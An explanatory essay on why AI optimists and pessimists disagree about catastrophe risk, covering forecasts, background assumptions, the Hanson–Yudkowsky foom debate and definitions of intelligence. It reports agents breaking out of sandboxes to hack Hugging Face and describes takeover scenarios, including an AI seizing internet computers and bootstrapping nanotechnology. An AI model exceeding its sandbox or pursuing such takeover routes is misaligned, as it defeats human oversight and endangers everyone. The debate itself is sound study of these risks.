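# Rival background assumptions about intelligence, progress and catastrophe in the dispute over AI risk

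## What do AI optimists and pessimists disagree about?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle cause a disaster for all of humanity, either by helping people build weapons or by escaping human control. Researchers, forecasters, economists and company founders have argued for about two decades over how likely that is. Their estimates differ greatly, even though they mostly know the same experiments and follow the same news. People who give a high probability are usually called pessimists or "doomers", and people who give a low one are called optimists or sceptics.

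Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the chance of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the risk higher if developers race ahead without precautions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

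Large panels tend to give estimates between such figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's people within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

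Estimates of AI risk differ partly because people define the risk differently. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) explains that people use p(doom), the informal shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, to mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Christiano's "takeover" is a loss of human control. In a lecture reported in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he defined it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is still a weaker claim than extinction. The exact numbers also deserve little trust. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, puts the risk at 10% to 20% and calls all such numbers gut feeling. But Hubinger and LeCun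 are both talking about human extinction, so differing definitions don't explain their disagreement.

### The terms of the dispute

Many pessimists think of intelligence as optimization, a search for the action, plan or design that scores best on some measure. A route planner optimizes travel time over a road map. A general planning a campaign does something similar, with far more possibilities to consider and a vaguer measure of success. On this view, intelligence is a capacity to steer events toward a goal, whatever that goal is.

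Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding one, under which a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superintelligence is a more advanced stage, which the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes as systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.

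Recursive self-improvement is one route from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI systems take over most of the work of building better AI systems, the better systems do that work faster or more skilfully, and this loop speeds up progress. The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is called the takeoff, whether it is fast or slow. "Foom" is a nickname for an extreme takeoff, in which a single system improves itself far past human ability in a short time and leaves everyone else behind. But a shortage of computing power or slow experiments could hold back the loop, and many firms could share the gains.

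Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people mean by their requests. It is hard partly because training rewards a system for its score on some measure, and the system can learn to score well without doing the task. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This threshold is much higher than the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which is the loss of a tenth of humanity, because humanity could recover from such a loss.

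### What AI can do in December 2026

The AI of two years ago is a poor guide to the present argument. A common measure of AI ability is the length of software task that a system can complete on half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. By Williams's account, that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024, and the recent pace amounts to eight- to sixteenfold growth a year. During 2026, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most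 famous open problem in mathematics. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and it thinks AI itself is probably behind most of the current acceleration. In July, OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction.

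### Disputing a fact and disputing how to read it

Some disagreements about AI are about plain facts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts) when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Test results will be enough to show who was closer, without a theory of intelligence.

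METR (2025) wrote of tests of how well AI can do AI research that "significant disagreement remains in interpreting the implications of these measurements". Some experts think that automating AI research would transform the economy, while others who accept the same measurements doubt that the effect would be so dramatic.

Suppose two engineers inspect a steel bridge that has carried traffic for sixty years. They agree on the length of every crack, the depth of the rust and the weight of the lorries. The first takes sixty years without failure as good evidence of a sound design, and expects any decline to be gradual enough for inspectors to catch. The second thinks steel under repeated load can weaken unseen and then break suddenly, so that every year of service uses up some of the bridge's life. Another decade without failure would reassure the first engineer and worry the second. Measuring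 the cracks again would not resolve their disagreement, but a laboratory test of how this particular steel fails might well change both their minds. How the steel fails is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger question in dispute.

The engineers have different background pictures, meaning the general assumptions that shape how a person reads particular evidence. Evidence can count for or against these assumptions, but they are much broader than a forecast about next year's models, and a single result seldom settles them.

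The break-in at Hugging Face, like the bridge, can be read in two ways. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay in leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. On his reading, such incidents are entirely preventable. A pessimist can agree about the sandboxes and still draw the opposite lesson, that an agent given a task will go through whatever barrier happens to be weak. The two sides disagree about whether well-built barriers will hold against more capable systems, and no one can settle that from a report on the July incident.

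Some evidence suggests that the timing of AI is not the main source of the gap. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* summarises a forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters both put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at around 90%. Yet the experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by that date at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The 2026 survey also supports this view. Telling experts that progress will be rapid instead of slow raises their median risk estimate from 2% to 10%. That fivefold increase is large, but published estimates differ by far more.

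Forecasters can also agree on a number but disagree about the reasons for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists broadly agreed on AI's effects but gave conflicting written reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenues greatly without any growth in the workforce.

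### Four background assumptions

Four assumptions account for much of the dispute. The table pairs each with its rival and gives the expectation that follows from it.

| Question | Assumption more common among pessimists | Assumption more common among optimists |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | **General optimization:** one ability to steer toward goals across many domains. A system that pulls ahead in research should pull ahead in strategy and persuasion as well, and can go far past the human level. | **A bundle of skills:** separate abilities and knowledge, each with its own cost. AI should be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and slow wherever knowledge has to come from observation and experiment. |
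| How does progress come? | **Lumpy:** a few large gains. Expect little warning, and perhaps one system or company far in front. | **Smooth:** many small gains. Expect visible warning signs, close rivals and time to adapt. |
| How easily does the world break? | **Fragile:** a capable actor could easily cause a catastrophe. One failure of control may be enough. | **Robust:** many barriers stand in the way. Expect accidents, some of them serious, and then repair and regulation. |
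| What kind of thing is advanced AI? | **An agent:** a decision-maker that pursues goals. If its goals differ from human ones, expect it to gather resources and resist shutdown. | **An economy:** many systems that competing firms build, sell and adopt. Expect change at the pace of investment and business practice, with law and rivals as checks. |

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Alexander debated the nature of intelligence in autumn 2026. Pinker thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that handles some kinds of problem well and others badly, and that can know no more about the world than observation and experiment have taught it. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, and that the models best at translation also tend to be the best at sonnets and political forecasts. His argument requires only that this improvement continue past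 the human level. Pinker's view also allows for better models, but it gives him no reason to expect that a model that becomes skilled at proofs will also become skilled at overthrowing a government.

Assumptions about the pace of progress and about the world's resilience depend on each other. Optimists and pessimists largely agree that AI will do serious damage at some point. In the survey of May and June, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute found that panelists disagreed about what would follow. Some expected such events to lead to protective rules long before deaths reached a tenth of humanity. That would require enough time between the first bad accident and the worst one. If progress comes in jumps, that time may be short, and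 a world that can withstand slow threats might not withstand this one.

Whether people think of advanced AI as an agent or as an economy determines which evidence seems relevant to them. Those who think of it as an economy will look at revenue, and part of Patel's interview is about why revenue growth is slowing if METR finds that AI progress has doubled its speed. Those who think of it as an agent will care more about what a system would do with its abilities than about what customers pay for them. On that view, a system could be dangerous even if it never left the data centre or earned a dollar.

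Modest differences on questions like these can produce a very large difference in the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe requires an AI system to gain a large lead in ability over people, to pursue goals they do not share, and to meet no barrier that stops it. A person who gives each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, arrives at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. A person who gives each step 12% arrives at about 0.17%. They differ by a factor of five on each step, so their final estimates differ by a factor of 125. The numbers are invented for illustration, but two people could disagree this much without either holding an absurd view about any single step.

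### More than two camps

Many people do not take all four answers from the same column, and even a rough classification of public opinion needs more than two categories. In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) distinguishes narratives of AI hype, doom, denial and normalcy. The website Doom or Bloom maps the views of public figures on the usual scale from bad outcomes to good ones, and adds a second scale for how much civilization will change. The second scale matters because a person can expect AI to change everything and be optimistic about it, or think it a weak technology and still expect it to do harm.

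The superforecasters of 2026 held a mixed position. They expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median of 2047 against 2050 if it arrives this century, and they thought a major harmful event was more likely. Yet about 70% of them predicted a positive overall effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. Williams defends another mixed position, which he calls responsible scepticism. He accepts that AI is heading toward self-improvement, greater-than-human ability and social transformation, but doubts that each will be as fast or as large as the pessimists expect. He adds that no sceptical argument he knows is decisive, so sceptics have to allow for being wrong.

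The economist Robin Hanson is even harder to classify. The writer Richard Hanania reasonably groups him with Pinker as an "anti-doomer", but the two men expect very different futures. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Hanson expects machine intelligence to make the world economy grow many times faster than it ever has, a change he compares to the arrival of farming and of industry. But he sees little chance of "foom", in which one system in one laboratory outruns the rest of the world combined, because he thinks of ability as a great stock of separate tools and knowledge, built up by many firms that trade with and copy one another. He therefore expects growth in the whole economy to jump even though the individual inventions behind it are small steps. He argued for much of this in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected the single system to win.

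## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky argue about in their 2008 debate?

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machines would one day do most of the world's thinking, and that the change could come fast. They disagreed about whether a single AI program, perhaps built by a small team, was likely to improve itself so much within weeks that nobody could stop it.

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog called Overcoming Bias. Hanson was an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a self-taught AI theorist at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They first debated in June, then argued in posts almost every day from mid-November to mid-December. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts. MIRI later collected the posts and many of the comments in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky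 AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

The book also has a transcript of a live debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, on 29 June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" (the mathematician I. J. Good's term for runaway recursive self-improvement) would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion. Before the debate 45 people backed it and 40 opposed it. Afterwards 32 backed it, 33 opposed it and many more were undecided. Hanson counted this as a win, but he added that contrarians usually win such debates.

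### A company that takes over the world

Hanson opened the main debate by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making tools. UberTool keeps its best tools for itself and uses them to build better ones. It plans to stay hidden until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

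He then gave a real case that came close. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team had shown a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen the future of computing earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. In "Friendly Teams" Hanson argued that the plan failed because good tools need a few large insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small AI project to conquer the world if Engelbart's plan could not.

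Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". A computer mouse makes an engineer a little more productive but doesn't change the engineer's brain, while Yudkowsky's argument was about a machine that improves the part of itself that does the thinking.

### Yudkowsky's argument for foom

Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as general optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random would almost never form something that could carry anyone to work, but engineers reliably build cars that can. Yudkowsky measured optimization in bits, where each extra bit halves the share of possibilities that are good enough. A design with forty bits of optimization would turn up by chance about once in a trillion (2⁴⁰) tries.

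In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", Yudkowsky distinguished an optimizer from the things it produces. Natural selection, a slow optimizer, produced cats, but cats do not redesign natural selection. Similarly, human brains produced writing and science, which help people think, but nobody has yet redesigned the brain. There have been a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which changed how selection worked by mixing the genes of two parents. For most of history, though, the optimizer has stayed nearly the same while its products accumulated. An AI that understood its own code could change the optimizer as well.

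A simple model shows why an AI's ability to improve itself could matter. Suppose researchers of fixed ability add the same amount, m, to an AI's ability every year. After t years they have added y = mt, a straight line. If the AI does the research instead, it improves faster the better it already is, so dy/dt = my and its ability grows as e^(mt), like money at compound interest. But human technology has already grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky therefore expected that once the researchers' own minds were improving, growth would either outrun the old curve or die out quickly. He thought smooth, gentle growth was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of just the right strength.

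Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. Each splitting atom causes an average of k further fissions. If k is 0.9994, the reaction fades. When Fermi's team had added a fifty-seventh layer and drawn out the control rod, k reached 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, so the intensity doubled fourteen times and grew about 16,000-fold. Someone who had watched the pile grow from one layer to fifty-six would have had no hint of this from the trend alone. For an AI, the equivalent of k is the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was inexact, because a program has to find a new improvement each time.

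Extra hardware could also push an AI over the threshold. In "Hard Takeoff" Yudkowsky imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more of them. It can now search for improvements with thousands of times more computing power, though it is no smarter than before, and each improvement it finds runs on all those machines. By contrast, human ancestors needed about five million years to grow brains five times as large.

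Yudkowsky defined foom in "Recursive Self-Improvement" as "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials molecule by molecule. The AI might get its first tools by ordering custom proteins online from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours.

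Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky allowed for a longer timescale, writing that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that organisations have kept secrets for two years before.

The reactor shows that a small change in k can make an enormous difference. It gives no reason to think that k for a real AI would be above one, and nobody in 2008 could measure it. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could calculate the path of a takeoff in advance, so he predicted only that it would be very fast.

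### Hanson's argument for shared growth

Hanson started from past accelerations in the growth of the whole human economy. By his rough estimates, the forager economy, which began about two million years ago, doubled about every 250,000 years. After farming began about 10,000 years ago, the economy doubled about every 1,000 years. Since industry began about 200 years ago, it has come to double about every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and more than 60 times faster again with industry.

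Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's forecast was slightly shorter, at a week to a month. He thought such a transition was likely within a century and would take a few years at most. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so Hanson was predicting drastic change. He also gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the historical pattern would break down.

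Hanson also inferred from this history that first movers have been losing their advantage. Early humans displaced their closest relatives almost entirely, because one species cannot copy another's genes. Farming spread about half by farmers taking over land and half by their neighbours copying them. Britain and northern Europe gained a great deal from starting the Industrial Revolution, but they needed trading partners, and other countries copied their methods. Hanson thought the advantage had shrunk mainly because useful information had become much harder to keep in one place. This is some evidence against a single winner, but three cases are very few, and Yudkowsky denied that farming and industry were the right comparisons for a self-improving mind.

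Hanson's view of innovation also made a sudden lead seem unlikely. In "Is the City-ularity Near?" (2010), he imagined planners who discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and use its wealth to rule the world. He argued that nobody worries about this because New York works well thanks to a great many details that no one fully understands, and a better street map would not be enough to lure its people to a new city in the desert. Hanson thought that minds, like cities, have too many interlocking parts for anyone to redesign them all at once.

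Hanson was unmoved by Yudkowsky's equations for a similar reason. In a real economy, he argued, dozens of factors change together, with several loops in which one kind of growth speeds up another, and the usual result is steady exponential growth. A model that includes two factors that speed each other up, but omits everything that slows them down, can produce a curve that goes to infinity. A real foom would need a loop much stronger than all the effects that dampen it.

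Hanson also tried to work out how much growth a foom would take. The world has about ten billion people, which is ten orders of magnitude more than one person, and the AI would start well below the level of a single human. He guessed that it would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, in about a week. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its ability would multiply that ability by only a million. Yudkowsky replied in the comments to "What Core Argument?" that this was the wrong calculation. He pictured some years of ordinary work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach nanotechnology, and further growth after that.

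Hanson was measuring the total capacity to get things done, which he compared to economic output, while Yudkowsky was measuring how much an AI had to improve before it could invent one decisive tool. If such a tool exists and a clever enough AI can get it quietly, the AI does not have to outproduce the world first. Hanson doubted this and found it extreme to suppose that a week-old program could turn a few mail-order proteins into an industry more powerful than everyone else's.

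### An objection to Hanson that needs no foom

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be whole-brain emulations, computer models of particular people's brains that are detailed enough to think and talk as those people do. In "Emulations Go Foom" he argued that investors would rush in, and dozens of groups would try, once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He could not see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead, or how it could resist selling emulated workers as soon as they were cheaper than human ones. He thought the owners might make trillions of dollars without coming close to ruling the world.

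Shulman replied with a scenario that did not depend on any theory of how minds improve. A government could scan a few experts it trusted completely and make millions of copies of them, all with the same aims. The copies could run the army, watch the population and work on better emulations at thousands of times human speed. They could return regularly to saved versions of themselves so their loyalty did not drift. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private firm.

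Hanson answered that profit-seeking firms would pick people for sanity and earning power, and that copies of one person might well quarrel. "Ever watch twins fight," he asked, "or ideologues fragment into factions?" That doubt is reasonable for copies that have lived apart for years, but less convincing if a government keeps restoring them from the same file. Trade and copying spread gains only if those in the lead choose to sell or fail to keep their secrets, and a state with a large military advantage might do neither.

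### Architecture and content

By December the argument had narrowed to what makes a mind powerful. Hanson defined a system's content as its small, modular features, and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. A medical student who learns the symptoms of another disease gains content, while a change in how the brain learns in general would be a change of architecture. If AIs improve mostly by gathering content, many firms can add to a common stock and the whole industry advances together. But if most of the improvement comes from a few architectural insights, the team that finds them first could leave the others far behind.

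Hanson and Yudkowsky both appealed to the work of Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s wrote Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules for finding new ideas. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but its progress eventually stalled. He concluded that it lacked insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier at once, as calculus did for physics. Lenat concluded instead that architecture is overrated, and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. He went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, in the hope that a program with enough knowledge could start to read and learn for itself.

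Hanson defended this plan in "I Heart Cyc". He wrote that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously the lesson its creator had drawn from it.

Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost nothing but "fake knowledge". He proposed a test: replace every English name in an AI's memory with a random symbol and see what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc would keep perhaps a little counting and logic. A chimpanzee trained to hold up signs that spell out "Paris is the capital of France" has not learned anything about France. Hanson replied that the test was unfair, because replacing every word a person spoke or heard with a random one would also stop them from holding a conversation, which is a real ability.

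Cyc did not settle the matter, because a system with both weak content and a weak design cannot show which one is holding it back. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc still did not learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content or the wrong kind, but Yudkowsky could just as easily blame the design.

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky estimated that "probably about ten" major insights were still missing, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He based this on a comparison of what cognitive scientists already understood with what they did not, and admitted that it was more of an intuition than a measurement. He also pointed to humans' great advantage over chimpanzees, whose brains have almost the same parts, and to the many known errors in human reasoning. He had written in 2008 that correcting those errors and eliminating other wasted effort could speed up the thinking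 part of science at least a thousandfold.

Hanson thought a flaw could be easy to see but hard to fix. He could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to build a car. In "Debating Yudkowsky", a summary he wrote after the live debate, he attributed most recent successes in AI to cheaper hardware and many small contributions combined. His example was Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He also reported that older AI researchers tended to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of earlier ones. This was better evidence than Yudkowsky's count of insights because it came from existing systems. But it described a field still far from human-level AI, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what would happen when the field reached that level.

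### Could AIs share what they learn?

Even large improvements need not produce a single winner if rivals can buy or copy them. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to use each other's improvements. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts are now in different languages, even if the two programs began with identical code. Sharing is harder still if the programs have different architectures. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can adapt that change for a program with another design. Programmers in 2008 shared raw data, but they almost never bought another system's learned knowledge and added it to their own. For the same reason, Yudkowsky expected self-improvements to stay with the AI that made them.

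Hanson answered in "Shared AI Wins" that every young technology looks like this. Inventors begin with many different designs, such as steam-powered cars and mail in pneumatic tubes. Customers and suppliers then settle on a few standards, and people who hold out for odd designs fall behind. Academic AI researchers shared little because they were rewarded for papers, while commercial programmers had much stronger reasons to make their products work together. He called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture "pure fantasy".

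The two men came back to secrecy at Jane Street. Yudkowsky said that an organisation willing to spend the money can keep its discoveries to itself, as the US National Security Agency does. Hanson asked why ordinary firms don't do so more often if it is that easy. Yudkowsky also mentioned an analysis by Shulman in which a firm whose emulations ran just 10% faster than its rivals' would soon have the whole market. But he conceded that a 10% lead would not be enough "in real life", because markets are inefficient. He knew of a study that had found fivefold differences in productivity between factories, with the worst taking ten years to close.

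That concession does not help Hanson much against a thousandfold lead. Yudkowsky also did not think that sharing among AIs would make humans safe. AIs might trade improvements with one another, but humans could not install them in their own brains, and would become like a country that cannot adopt any new technology. The AIs could then agree to write "the statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the legal system. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace with one another, and that robbing humans would put those institutions at risk. Even if he was right that growth would be shared, he needed this argument to show that humans would keep a place in the new economy.

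### What both men expected

Early in the debate, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed the points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and some people should already be working on how to make it friendly to humans. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it below 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. At Jane Street, Hanson said again that someone should work on the danger, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

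Their forecasts for everything else were much further apart.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | An AI that programmers write by hand | Brain emulations, in about two to six decades |
| How fast is the change? | Weeks or hours, though two years would be fast enough | A few years, after which the economy doubles every week to month |
| Who is ahead afterwards? | One AI | Many owners, some of them immensely rich |
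| Where does the new ability come from? | A few deep insights, then self-improvement | Content that many developers accumulate, on cheaper hardware |
| What should people do? | Work out beforehand how to give an AI good values that survive its changes to itself | Test AIs, slow down where needed and make developers pay for the harm they do |

The advice in the last row depends on the forecasts above it. If an AI goes from weak to unstoppable in a week, nobody can learn from its early mistakes, and its behavior while weak is poor evidence of how it will behave later. Yudkowsky concluded that its makers must understand it thoroughly before they switch it on. For the same reason, he was "emphatically not" using neural networks, whose makers could not explain how the networks solved problems. Hanson expected years of commercial use, with customers, insurers and courts watching, so he thought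 people could correct many faults as they appeared.

### How they have restated their views

Neither man gave up his main position. For the 2013 volume, Yudkowsky wrote a long technical report on how much extra ability an AI gains from investing in its own thinking. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, with a post listed in LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* as "I Still Don't Get Foom". In 2017 they disagreed again over AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go.

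Hanson has also debated other people who share Yudkowsky's fears. In a 2024 podcast debate, he judged AI progress by how many human jobs it had taken over, and on that measure thought human-level AI could be a century away. He still expected economic growth to speed up suddenly at some point, with the economy's doubling time falling from 15 years to about two months. He again explained past accelerations by how quickly people make innovations and how quickly these spread, and he thought the spreading mattered more. His opponent later objected that this could favour foom, because a discovery could pass between the parts of one very large AI in under a millisecond, with no need for a market or a community of users. The history Hanson cites has no example of an innovator that large, so it is a weak guide to what one could do.

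Yudkowsky's most prominent recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for an international halt to the work. Yudkowsky is far more certain of disaster here than the 10% in Hanson's list would suggest, but in 2008 that number was for a sudden takeover by one AI. The book's claim is about what happens once a superintelligence exists, and it doesn't require the machine to get there within weeks or hours.

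## Is intelligence one general ability or a collection of skills?

The question of what intelligence is underlay Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about architecture and content. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky discussed a catalogue of 71 definitions compiled by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts", but thought the 18 from AI researchers were at least of some use to an engineer.

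### Intelligence as general optimization

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two conditions to what he called optimization in the debate with Hanson. "Efficient" means that the resources used matter as well as the result. Natural selection produced the eye and the wing, but it took hundreds of millions of years, so Yudkowsky called it stupid by human standards. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from animals that excel at one skill. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other does, while a person can watch both and copy either.

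Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned a similar idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and measured it like this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. An environment, μ, is a program that takes in those actions and returns observations and rewards. It might be a maze, a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The agent's score, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is a weighted sum of its expected rewards in every environment a computer could run.

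The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit in the environment's program. An environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program counts for about a millionth. An agent therefore gains little from a trick that works in one complex environment, and much more from handling simple regularities well. The LessWrong Wiki traces this weighting to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and relates the measure to Yudkowsky's definition. But Legg and Hutter left out efficiency. The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's theoretical design AIXI, needs more computing power than any real machine could have.

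Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no general method exists for finding K. Any ranking of agents by general intelligence also depends on the choice of programming language, which affects the length of programs and therefore which environments count as simple. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly, and for this reason they called the measure "entirely subjective".

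### Intelligence as a bundle of skills

Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" in a 2022 exchange about the language model GPT-3 on the blog of the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He suggested defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) reports a remark that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had defined intelligence almost identically decades earlier.

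The definition is also very close to Legg and Hutter's, but Pinker drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that because the definition includes the goal and the environment, there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". The same basketball strategy can be clever or stupid depending on whether the team wants to win or lose, and on whether it plays under professional or college rules. He expected no all-purpose superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

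Pinker has long defended g, the general factor in human intelligence, which is a statistical summary of the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why g should stop making sense a little beyond the cleverest human. Pinker answered, in a reply Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, that g describes differences among people and explains nothing about how minds work. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have better suspension and a better sound system too, but nobody could design an engine from the rating. He added that computers had beaten people at parts of IQ tests since the 1970s, such as recalling strings of digits, and that this had not helped them to drive or to cure cancer.

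François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or giving the system huge amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose two students pass the same Spanish exam, one after six months of study and the other after six years. They have the same skill, but the first learned it far more efficiently, unless she had a head start, such as growing up speaking Italian.

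GPT-3 learned language much less efficiently than children do. Pinker pointed out that it had trained on half a trillion words, equal to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk quite well after three years. This difference is real, but it matters less to the argument about risk, because a system that needs that much text can still be dangerous if a company can train it in a few months.

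Chollet's position is milder than Pinker's. He accepts that some systems are much more general than others, but thinks generality only makes sense relative to a range of tasks. Human intelligence, in his view, is broad within the range of problems that people meet, but not especially so outside it. In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, he supported this view with the no-free-lunch theorems, a set of mathematical results.

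### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of these theorems in 1997. They proved that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

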